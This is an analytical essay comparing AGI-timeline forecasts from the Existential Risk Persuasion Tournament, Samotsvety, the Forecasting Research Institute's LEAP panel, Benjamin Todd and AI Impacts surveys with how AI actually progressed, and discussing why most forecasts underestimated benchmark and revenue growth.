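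AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* describes a more successful revenue forecast. The group's *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and progress accelerates sharply, predicted that OpenAI's annualized revenue would reach $18 billion, and it reached about $20 billion. The group published the scenario in April 2025, so it had several months' more information than the survey's participants. It also expected OpenAI's market value to rise faster than it did.

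The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official ratings of the risks from its models. The median chances were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting on their own and 30% for help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose, so the forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. With only three questions, that score mostly reflects the low forecast for weapons. OpenAI dropped a fourth category, persuasion, before anyone could score it.

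Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the survey, made similar errors. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she reports that she was somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and far too pessimistic about revenue, although she had thought she usually made the opposite mistakes. Her next forecasts were too low on capabilities as well. According to the newsletter's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she forecast in January how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 50% success by the end of 2026, and by early March her figure already seemed clearly too short.

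### Did people with earlier AGI dates do better?

Epoch AI compared participants who expected machines to outperform human workers at everything by 2030 with those who expected it later. The early group made higher benchmark forecasts, but it scored −0.014 on average and the late group scored +0.059, where higher is better. Individual scores ranged from about −6 to 2, so the difference is tiny and could easily be chance.

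A year of benchmark results therefore gave almost no reason to trust one group's AGI dates over the other's. Two people can also make the same forecast for every benchmark and still disagree by decades about AGI. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, whose median date was around 2031, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, who has argued that AGI is several decades away. Much of their disagreement is about how much benchmark scores reveal about progress towards AGI, so scoring their benchmark forecasts would not settle it.

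### From the pace of progress to a date

A date for AGI depends on how fast AI is improving and on how much improvement AGI requires. As a rough formula,

years to wait = remaining progress ÷ progress per year.

In October 2026, Metaculus's median forecast put general AI about four years away. If its forecasters are right about how much progress remains but expect only 80% of the true pace, the wait will be 3.2 years. If they are right about the pace but general AI needs twice as much progress as they think, the wait will be eight years. Benchmark forecasts can reveal the first error but not the second, which is five times as large in this example.

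Even the evidence about pace is weaker than the number of questions suggests. Epoch AI notes that scores on the survey's benchmarks tend to rise together, perhaps because they depend on the same underlying ability. One unusually good model can make five forecasts too low at once, so five benchmarks in one year provide much less evidence than five independent tests would.

Small errors in growth also compound. A forecaster who repeated the survey's mistake and expected revenue to grow 3.4 times a year instead of 4.8 would underestimate revenue by a factor of 1.4 after one year and 2.8 after three. Forecasters can correct their estimates each year, but someone making a plan now for 2035 cannot wait for the corrections. Nor will planners be able to keep checking that plan against today's benchmarks. Sarma and colleagues observe that leading benchmarks often reach their ceiling within two years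 of release, and forecasters must then start again on new ones with little history.

Questions about what AI does outside benchmarks test more of the reasoning behind a predicted AGI date than benchmark questions do. RE-Bench gives an AI separate, well-defined research problems with quick feedback, so a score above the human level does not show that the AI could run a real research project. The survey's questions about the wider world give conflicting evidence, because forecasters expected too little revenue and too much public concern. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* announced a new survey that also covers "uplift", presumably how much AI speeds up people's work. If benchmark scores keep rising as forecast while uplift lags well behind, that would support people like Erdil who think AGI is further away than the scores suggest.

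## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022 to build a longer record than a single year of benchmark results can provide. Its researchers asked the same people about events in 2024, 2030, 2050 and 2100, so that they could later check whether people who forecast the near future accurately tend to hold any particular view of the distant future. The participating superforecasters gave AGI about a 1% chance of arriving by 2030.

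### Experts and superforecasters in one team

About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters. The rest were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats and related subjects. The institute's accounts differ on which group had 80 members and which had 89.

According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first made forecasts alone and then discussed them online, superforecasters with other superforecasters and experts with other experts. The organisers next merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and everyone debated again before submitting new individual forecasts. Each team also wrote up its main arguments. The tournament had 59 questions, which the institute now counts as 172, presumably because many covered several dates.

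Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* describes the hope that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill at prediction would lead both groups to the same good answers. The organisers offered money for accurate forecasts and for written arguments that improved other people's forecasts. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock argue that such work could save a great many lives even if it improved foresight only one to five years ahead.

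### Paying for a forecast about 2100

Forecasters can't wait until 2100 to collect a prize, so for distant questions the organisers used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting other skilled forecasters' answers. In the standard version, the organiser divides forecasters with good records into two separate groups, and each person predicts the other group's median forecast. The smaller the squared distance between the prediction and that median, the larger the prize.

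A forecaster who expects the other group to study the question carefully and answer honestly can best match its answer by doing the same. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* calls the accurate answer a Schelling point, the choice people settle on when they must match each other without communicating.

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) tested the method in *Reciprocal Scoring* on questions whose answers they could check. They randomly assigned forecasters to reciprocal scoring, ordinary scoring against the outcome, or a control group with no reward for accuracy. Forecasters under reciprocal scoring were about as accurate as those under ordinary scoring, and both did better than the control group. In a second study, superforecasters used the method to estimate how 13 US government policies would affect deaths from COVID-19. Their answers converged, but this is weaker evidence than the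 randomised test because the method rewards convergence.

The paper also explains how reciprocal scoring can go wrong. Suppose Anna, Bob and Charlie must say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if all three give the same number. They could answer zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Any of these answers can win, and once the other two have settled on one, the third has no reason to give a different number.

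The proposed remedy is to include one person, say Anna, who always does the serious work, and to tell the others that she is taking part. Bob and Charlie can then win only by working hard too. But the remedy also requires everyone who works hard to reach the same answer, which is doubtful for AGI, since the XPT's participants argued for months and their forecasts stayed more than a decade apart.

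This scoring method also fails when forecasters think the other group is biased. Someone who privately gives AGI a 20% chance by 2030, but expects the other group's median to be 2%, does best by answering 2%. Karger and colleagues reply that there is little reason to expect bias from forecasters with excellent records. That is reasonable for elections and epidemics, but nobody has a record of forecasting AGI.

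Private information causes a similar problem, since a fact the other group does not know will not affect its median. The paper proposes using large teams that share what they find. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. This helps with an obscure article in a foreign language, but not with an unpublished result inside an AI company, which none of the 50 could find.

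The XPT asked participants for their own forecasts and their predictions of others' forecasts. Participants therefore had no need to disguise their beliefs about 2100, but also no direct financial reason to get them right.

### The forecasts for advanced AI

The tournament had two questions about AGI. One was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, author of *Superintelligence*, would affirm that AGI existed. The other was when a single "advanced AI" system would pass four tests: a two-hour adversarial Turing test, questions across many fields of expertise, interview-level programming problems, and the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. This is close to Metaculus's definition of general AI, with the Atari game in place of the model car.

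The table uses figures from Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI dates with the institute. The range in brackets covers the middle 90% of the probability.

| Group | Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median date of advanced AI | Advanced AI by end of 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% | 2060 (2035 to 2120) | about 5% |
| All experts | 3% | 45.5% | 85% | 2046 (2029 to 2097) | about 21% |
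| AI experts only | 9% | 46% | 87% | 2046 (2029 to 2100) | about 21% |

The superforecasters' figure for 2035 comes directly from their forecast, because 2035 is their 5% date. For the experts, 2035 lies six of the seventeen years between their 5% date and their median, so a straight line gives

5% + 45% × (6 ÷ 17) ≈ 21%.

For the Bostrom question, the same method gives about 6% for superforecasters, 14% for all experts and 18% for AI experts. The superforecasters' answers to both questions therefore imply around a one in twenty chance of AGI by the end of 2035. On 31 October 2022, when the tournament's forecasts closed, Metaculus's median for general AI was 2040, twenty years earlier than the superforecasters' median for advanced AI, even though Metaculus's question also required a robot.

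These medians come from few people. About 30 superforecasters answered the Bostrom question but only five AI experts did, so the AI experts' 9% is the middle answer of five. Estimates of very small probabilities can also depend on how researchers ask for them. A reader commenting on the institute's announcement of the results said that in a related survey of the public, estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when people answered in odds instead of percentages. An institute employee replied that tournament participants were probably less susceptible to this effect.

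The superforecasters' low figures fit their other answers. Hadshar reports that the institute put some of those answers into a model by Ajeya Cotra, which estimates when developers could afford the computing power to train AI as transformative as the Industrial Revolution. The model gave about 3% by 2030 and 20% by 2050, close to the superforecasters' direct forecasts about Bostrom. Cotra's own inputs in 2020 had given about 8% and 46%. The agreement is only partial support, because the calculation kept Cotra's assumptions about how much computing power such an AI would need.

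A survey held after the tournament, which offered no prizes, defined AGI as AI that could cheaply replace all human labour or have equally profound effects. Superforecasters gave this a 13% chance by 2070, although in the tournament they had given advanced AI a 50% chance by 2060. Many of them apparently expected AI to pass the four tests long before it could do all human work.

The forecasters did not always answer carefully, however. Superforecasters gave a 3.8% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070, but only 3% by 2100, even though the longer period includes every year up to 2070. The experts' medians were 16% and 10%. The survey called the event "transformative AI" in the 2070 question but not in the 2100 one, and the label may have raised the 2070 estimates.

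### Four months of argument

Experts and superforecasters disagreed about the risks as well as the dates. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 20% chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war.

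Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views.

Hadshar quotes the teams' summaries, which help explain why. People who expected AGI early extrapolated from the impressive models of the previous year or two. Their opponents pointed to about 75 years of optimistic predictions that had failed to allow for unforeseen obstacles. Participants also disagreed about whether larger models would be enough or researchers still needed a fundamental breakthrough. Neither side could settle these disputes by looking up a fact. One team wrote that most of its members "might drastically underestimate the near-future advances of AI".

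The format also hindered discussion. In the comments on the institute's announcement, one participant recalled often waiting more than a week for feedback and forgetting the details by the time it came. Most teammates were identified only by anonymous usernames. Another participant had wanted to arrange calls, because comment threads seemed a poor way to explore complicated disagreements.

Some of the gap may also come from who took part. Commenters citing the full report say that 51% of the experts and 19% of the superforecasters dropped out, and that 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Many people in that movement worry about AI, so the experts who stayed may have been more concerned about it than their colleagues elsewhere. The tournament therefore cannot show what AI researchers in general believed in 2022.

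### The questions that have settled

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares those answers with the forecasts. Both groups had expected much less progress in AI than occurred. The table gives the chance each group had assigned to each result.

| Result | AI experts | Superforecasters |
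|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts gave each of the four results two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the results were independent, multiplying these ratios would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But all four came from the same general improvement in language models, so the evidence is much weaker, perhaps only a little stronger than a single result would provide. The experts also thought each result less likely than not, so their record is good only in comparison with the superforecasters'.

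On climate technology, by contrast, both groups overestimated progress, and the experts did worse than the superforecasters. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, whereas the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 0.01 million tonnes that year. Superforecasters had expected 32 times as much and experts 60 times as much.

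In both fields, the experts expected faster change than the superforecasters, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about green technology. The AI experts may have forecast better because they knew more, or because people commonly expect rapid progress in their own subject and AI happened to progress rapidly in these years. There were too few questions to tell which explanation is right.

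Across all 38 questions the groups were almost equally accurate, and both easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. The typical participant did no better than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, which favored the no-change rule. The participants' median forecast was much more accurate than the typical participant's, probably enough to beat the no-change rule but not trend extrapolation. Neither rule helps much with forecasting AGI. Predicting no change means predicting that AGI will never arrive, and extending a trend gives a date only if someone first decides what level of ability counts as AGI.

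The tournament's larger purpose was to see whether accurate short-range forecasters held different long-range views than less accurate ones. So far, the institute has found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on the settled questions and their estimates of risks by 2100. The short-range scores therefore don't help in choosing between the superforecasters' 5% and the experts' 21% for advanced AI by 2035.

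People who were better at predicting other participants' forecasts tended to give lower estimates of the risk of catastrophe and extinction. This may only reflect how the measure works, rather than support the optimists. People often assume that others think as they do, so someone whose estimate is far above the median will probably guess the median badly, whether or not the high estimate is right.

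The next large group of questions will resolve in 2030, including whether Bostrom has said by then that AGI exists. The AI experts put the probability at 9% and the superforecasters at 1%. If he has, the result will favour the experts' forecast by nine to one, but if he hasn't, it will favour the superforecasters' by only 99 to 91, which is hardly any evidence.

### Another team with a strong record

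The forecasting group Samotsvety met on 21 January 2023 to update its AGI dates. Eight members gave AGI an average chance of 31% by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100, and their median dates averaged 2041. Linear interpolation between 2030 and 2041 gives a chance of about 40% by the end of 2035, eight times the XPT superforecasters' figure for advanced AI.

Samotsvety (2023) defined AGI by an adversarial Turing test. The human contestants would come from the top 5% of the population for general knowledge and could consult experts. The AI would pass if at least half of the judges found it more human than at least a third of the contestants. Members were to follow the spirit of this definition and ignore awkward edge cases, which probably made their forecasts somewhat earlier than a strict reading would have.

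Differences in definitions explain some of the gap between Samotsvety's forecasts and the XPT's, but probably not most of it. Comparing Samotsvety's 31% by 2030 with the superforecasters' 1% exaggerates the effect of definitions, because the 1% answered a question that depended on Bostrom's opinion. The XPT's question on advanced AI is a fairer match, since it also required a hard Turing test. The superforecasters gave advanced AI only a 5% chance by 2035, so the probability they gave it by 2030 must have been lower.

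The three months between the forecasts matter because OpenAI released ChatGPT during them, on 30 November 2022. Samotsvety had previously estimated a 32% chance of advanced AI by late 2042, and in January 2023 it raised this to just over 50%. The XPT superforecasters' dates imply roughly 18% by 2042, so before that update the two groups' estimates for 2042 differed by less than a factor of two. Samotsvety attributed the change to more time spent on the subject, hands-on use of the latest systems, and less reliance on general statistical rules about how often technologies arrive.

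The members' median dates for AGI ranged from 2034 to 2060, and their probabilities of AGI by 2030 ranged from 20% to 40%. They also thought that AGI by 2030 would be about 20% more likely if China neither blockaded nor invaded Taiwan. If that is a relative increase, it would raise the 31% to about 37%.

Samotsvety's members may have had an advantage because they had studied AI more closely than most superforecasters. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* also points to a selection effect, since people who find early AGI plausible may be more likely to study AI. Samotsvety notes that its track record comes mostly from geopolitical and technology questions that resolved within a year.

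Superforecasters are sometimes less cautious than experts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, superforecasters expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks reliably by 2028, two years before the experts' median.

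## The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel

The XPT recorded its participants' views only once, a month before ChatGPT appeared. Since mid-2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has also run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), in which the same group answers questions about AI roughly every month. In spring 2026 the panel's median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and expected that agreement in 2050 if it happened. That implies about a 10% to 14% chance by the end of 2035, compared with 72% on Metaculus's general AI question, whose tests are in most respects easier. Several of the panel's short-range forecasts have already turned out too low.

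### Who answers

LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) lists 277 experts: 63 computer scientists, 57 people working in industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks. Fewer than a quarter are computer scientists, so the panel is better suited to questions about jobs or regulation than to questions about what the next model will be able to do. Fifty-eight superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public also answered the survey. Most of the public group had been unusually engaged participants in earlier research. The institute weights their answers to match the US population, but weighting cannot correct for their greater interest in surveys.

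Each group answers the same questions over the same few weeks, so the institute can compare their medians. Participants also write down their reasons, because the project is meant to explain why people hold their views, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). Philip Tetlock, who led the Good Judgment Project, is the institute's chief scientist. His colleagues hope to identify the most accurate near-term forecasters and see what they predict for later years, although the XPT found almost no relationship between near-term accuracy and long-term forecasts.

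The main advantage of a fixed panel is that a change in its median is less likely to come from a change in who is answering. Sarma and colleagues note that repeated questioning may help separate real changes of mind from noise. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, the institute asked how important AI would be by 2040 on the writer Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale, which ranks credit cards at 7 and the rise of humans at 10. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters of the 264 stayed within one point of their first answer, despite nine months of fast progress in AI.

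### An 80% chance, and then 2050

The AGI question comes from the panel's eighth survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. It concerns a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional in "every primarily non-physical occupation", on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each. The comparison is with human performance in 2025, and the system may cost at most five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

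The word "every" makes this definition demanding. A system that beat most lawyers, programmers and accountants would still fail if it was a mediocre air traffic controller. Unlike Metaculus's definition of general AI, this one doesn't require a robot. In a footnote, the Forecasting Research Institute also describes the standard as beating "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. That is harder than beating the 90th percentile, so panellists may not all have had the same threshold in mind.

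The institute asked for the chance that more than half of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and for the year in which this will happen if it does. The median expert gave an 80% chance and the year 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. All three dates assume that the panel reaches agreement before 2100, so the overall chance of agreement by each date is lower.

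| By the end of | Experts, if the panel agrees before 2100 | Experts, overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2035 (estimated) | 12% to 18% | 10% to 14% |
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The 2035 row needs an assumption about how the first 25% is distributed. Spreading it evenly over the 13.6 years from the survey to the end of 2039 gives

25% × (9.6 ÷ 13.6) ≈ 18%,

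or 14% after multiplying by 0.8. That is probably a little high. The experts' probability rises by about 1.8 points a year before 2039 and 2.3 points a year over the following decade, so it presumably starts low and climbs. Smooth curves through the three published dates give roughly 12% to 14%, or about 10% or 11% overall. Whatever the shape, the overall chance by the end of 2035 cannot exceed 20%. These figures multiply the medians of two separate answers, which only approximates what a typical expert believes.

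The overall chance of AGI does not reach 50% until about 2057, halfway between the 2050 and 2065 dates. Saying that experts expect AGI by 2050 leaves out the 80% probability.

The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047. The institute's summary includes no other dates for them, so their chance by the end of 2035 is known only to be below 40%. If their forecasts were spread out like the experts', it would be a few points above the experts' chance. Either figure is well above the 5% that superforecasters gave for advanced AI in 2022, even though LEAP's definition is harder to meet.

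The Forecasting Research Institute ran its next two surveys, for *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* and its successor, from May to July 2026. It asked how risks and benefits would differ if AI progressed slowly or rapidly by 2030, but did not ask for a new AGI date.

### A forecast of the panel's own opinion

Letting the panel decide whether AGI exists avoids having to write exact tests for every office job, but the date then includes the time it takes to persuade a majority. If a qualifying system appeared in 2034 and most panellists accepted it only in 2037, the answer would be 2037. There will also be no panel to ask in 2039, let alone 2050, unless the organisers extend the project, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes as lasting three years.

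Forecasts of opinion are easy to misread, and the institute itself misreported one from its first survey. The survey described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI by 2030, ranging from a capable assistant to AI that matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work. Panellists predicted what share of the panel would choose each scenario as the closest match to reality. The average expert expected 23% to choose the rapid scenario, which the institute first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

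An expected share of votes is not a probability. One expert might be certain that 23% of the panel will call progress rapid and the rest will call it something slower, which leaves no chance of a majority choosing the rapid scenario. Another might see a 23% chance of progress so fast that everyone chooses that scenario, and a 77% chance that nobody does. Both would answer 23%. After readers pointed out the mistake in November 2025, the institute corrected the wording. The AGI question is better in this respect because experts directly estimate the probability of a majority.

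*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* makes the separate complaint that respondents had only three scenarios to choose from. Anyone who expected less progress than in the slow scenario had to choose it anyway. The survey asked for the closest match, so that choice was valid, but the results don't show how many people expected less.

### Forecasts already overtaken

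Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Todd argued in a March 2025 article that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, and he joined LEAP that August. He therefore has an interest in showing that progress was fast, but he also scored his own forecasts and found that about half of them predicted progress that was too slow. The table combines his figures with the institute's.

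| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd, higher than most of the panel: 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard problems (programming) | Median expert: 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% or 53% around the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task completed 80% of the time | Medians for the end of 2026: experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3 | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
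| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

The two sources give different results for LiveCodeBench Pro. The benchmark's problem set changes over time, and the hard part of the set from the third quarter of 2025 had only 15 problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on those problems, which means it solved five. The institute treats this as a minimum for settling the question, because a later result could be higher. Todd gives 53% by the end of 2025, which would mean solving eight of 15 problems. His figure most likely comes from a newer set or a better run, though neither source confirms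 this.

Each of the 15 problems is worth almost seven percentage points, and luck in the choice of problems could easily move a score by 12 points. A commenter on the institute's article gave another reason for caution, which is that GPT-5.2 added only two problems to those that some model could already solve. The four best models before it had each solved just one of the 15, but together they had solved three different problems. Even so, the lower result was more than double the experts' median for 2026, and it equalled their median for 2030 within weeks of the survey.

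The task-length measure comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the length of a task as the time a human expert needs for it. The AI usually works several times faster. When the panel's survey opened on 20 April 2026, the record for tasks completed 80% of the time was 1.5 hours. Less than three weeks later, while the survey was still open, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model at three hours and six minutes. The experts' forecast of 3.4 hours will be right only if the record rises by just another 10% or so in the rest of the year. Todd forecast six hours and thinks his forecast is on track.

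The experts' longer-range forecast also looks slow. Their median date for eight-hour tasks was 2030, compared with 2037 for the public. Going from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to eight hours at the end of 2030 is little more than one doubling in four years, yet a single new model had just doubled the record.

The revenue forecasts were much too low, as they were in the 2025 survey. Even *AI 2027*, which describes extremely rapid progress, projected that the leading AI company would be earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026. Anthropic was earning at a rate of about $65 billion a year by then. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies together by the end of 2026 may be too high, although he still regards that as within his stated range.

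Because the list was drawn up in October, it exaggerates how often forecasters were too low, though not the size of the individual misses. A record can still rise before the end of the year, so a year-end forecast can already have proved too low but not yet too high. Of the five measures in the table, only the share of work tasks had reached its forecast date.

Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, that experts did somewhat better, and that company leaders were slightly too optimistic. He suggests that what the leaders predicted within six months tended to happen in six to 18 months. This standard is generous, since it allows a prediction to take three times as long as the leaders said. In late 2025 the institute found that where superforecasters and experts differed, the superforecasters usually expected less progress. By spring 2026, however,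 the superforecasters' median date for AGI was earlier than the experts'.

### Why the numbers were too low

In early 2025, AI had been improving faster for about a year, and nobody knew whether that would last. Todd says he often set his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. That was reasonable given the uncertainty, but small differences in pace compound quickly. Suppose an ability doubled once a year on the old trend and doubles twice a year on the new one. Over two years, it would improve fourfold on the old trend and sixteenfold on the new one. A forecaster who expects three doublings, midway between the two trends, predicts an eightfold improvement, which is half the true figure if the new trend continues. Todd adds that he gave too little weight to the chance of progress speeding up again.

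He also misread how benchmark scores rise. A score must stay between 0% and 100%, so steady progress usually produces an S-shaped curve, flat near the bottom and top and steep in the middle. A common way to describe such a curve is to assume that the odds of solving a problem, p ÷ (1 − p), grow by the same factor in each period. When the score is low, doubling the odds roughly doubles the score. A rise from 2% to 4% is then about as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%, although it looks much smaller.

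The next table extends a rise from 2% to 4% along a straight line, which adds two percentage points each period, and along an S-curve, which doubles the odds each period.

| Periods after the start | Straight line | S-curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% |
| 1 | 4% | 4% |
| 3 | 8% | 14% |
| 5 | 12% | 40% |
| 7 | 16% | 72% |
| 9 | 20% | 91% |

For the first few periods, the two forecasts are close enough that a forecaster would see little reason to change method. After nine periods, the straight line is more than 70 points too low. Extending the steep middle of the curve gives forecasts that are too high. Participants in the 2025 survey seem to have made this error when they expected scores on SWE-bench Verified to keep climbing quickly.

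An S-curve alone does not explain the rise in FrontierMath scores. The best score rose from about 24% at the end of 2024 to about 40% a year later, which roughly doubled the odds of a correct answer. At the same pace, it would have reached about 54% by September 2026. Todd reports 94%, which would require the odds to have grown more than twentyfold in nine months. Changes in the test or in how people ran the models may account for part of the jump. Otherwise, progress on these problems became several times faster in 2026, and a forecaster who used the right curve but assumed the 2025 pace would still have predicted far too low a score.

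By the end of 2025 Todd had corrected both mistakes, and he reports that his later forecasts were more accurate. But the METR forecast shows that in April and May 2026 the panel as a whole still expected a slowdown. This matters for the panel's AGI date, which comes from the same survey.

If AI is improving twice as fast as the panel's members expected, that would not necessarily halve their forecast wait, because part of it may depend on other obstacles, such as high running costs or the time needed to convince a majority. The panel's median of 2050 is 24 years from spring 2026. If the whole wait depended on AI's abilities, doubling the rate of progress would move the median to 2038. If half of it depended on other obstacles, the median would move only to 2044. Both dates are after 2035, and both still assume that the panel reaches agreement this century. The panel's errors in forecasting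 benchmarks are a reason to raise its estimate of 10–14% for 2035, but they do not show by how much.

### The economy moved as expected

Todd agreed with most forecasters that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by late 2026, and he judges that this forecast was right. It deserves less credit than a correct forecast of an unusual event, because a forecast of little change in the whole economy over 18 months is nearly always correct. Still, it shows that people can badly underestimate AI's abilities and be right about its wider effects.

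The fast growth in revenue is consistent with this. Revenue of $100 billion a year is about a third of 1% of US output, which is roughly $30 trillion. Even if customers received several times as much value as they paid for, the gain would be hard to distinguish from ordinary economic fluctuations. AI could also have a large effect on particular groups without a visible change in the totals. In the institute's survey of late 2025, the median expert expected people with no more than a year's experience to remain at about 7% of new hires at the 15 largest technology companies until 2040, compared with 15% in 2019 and 2023. Some panellists blamed AI and others blamed general economic conditions.

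The panel expects economic growth to rise slowly even if AI advances rapidly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, published after the survey of June and July 2026, reports what panellists expected if the rapid scenario came true by 2030. The median expert expected advanced economies to be growing by 5% a year in 2050, compared with about 2% over the past two decades, and gave a one in ten chance of growth of at least 10%. By 2050, 20 years would have passed since AI matched the best humans at nearly everything. Either most experts think that shortages of energy and materials and the need for permission will hold back growth for decades, or they have not taken the scenario literally.

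For a planner, the date of AGI and the date of its economic effects are therefore separate forecasts. The short record so far gives some reason to move the dates for AI's abilities earlier, but much less reason to do so for its effects on national output.

### Surveys of AI researchers since 2016

LEAP is too new to show how expert opinion has changed over a decade. Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences about human-level AI. Its surveys define two milestones. High-level machine intelligence is reached when unaided AI can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour is reached when machines could be built to do the work of every occupation better and more cheaply than people.

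| Survey | High-level machine intelligence, median | Full automation of labour, median | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | – | – |
| 2022 | 2059 or 2060 | 2164 | about 105 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The two dates for 2022 come from slightly different calculations. AI Impacts first reported a wait of 36.6 years from mid-2022, which ends in early 2059. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) later described the 2023 median of 2047 as 13 years earlier than the 2022 median, which puts the 2022 median at 2060.

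The forecast's fall of about 13 years is striking because AI Impacts ran the two surveys only 14 months apart and asked mostly the same questions. ChatGPT came out between them. The sample also grew from about 700 people at two conferences to 2,778 at six conferences and journals, so a change in who answered could have contributed to the fall.

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the results of the latest survey. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, reports that the group invited people at 19,874 email addresses and that about 10% replied. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts drew its sample. The answers were also more than 18 months old when the results came out in September 2026. They predate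 the advances of 2025 and 2026, so their median of 2042 is not directly comparable with LEAP's figures from spring 2026.

Sarma and colleagues ask whether predicted dates for AGI have moved earlier because of real evidence or because of an old habit of placing AGI 15 to 25 years ahead. That habit could explain the 2024 median, which was 18 years away, but not the 2016 median, which was 45 years away.

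### Two questions, half a century apart

The medians for the two milestones contradict each other. In 2024 researchers put full automation of labour 56 years after high-level machine intelligence, but full automation, as AI Impacts defines it, should come no later. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people could also do every occupation. Slow adoption by employers cannot explain the difference, because both definitions are about what machines could do.

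This is a framing effect, in which people give different answers to questions that mean nearly the same thing. AI Impacts assigns the milestones to participants at random, so the researchers who answered about occupations were not more sceptical to begin with. The organisers say it is unclear why the difference is so large, though the definitions and wording may contribute.

A likely explanation is that people make one general judgement about how good AI will become when they read "every task", but think of particular jobs when they read "any occupation". A researcher may then picture a surgeon, a judge and a nursery teacher, and give the date for whichever seems hardest to replace. The hardest task should delay high-level machine intelligence just as much, but the question about tasks doesn't prompt people to look for it.

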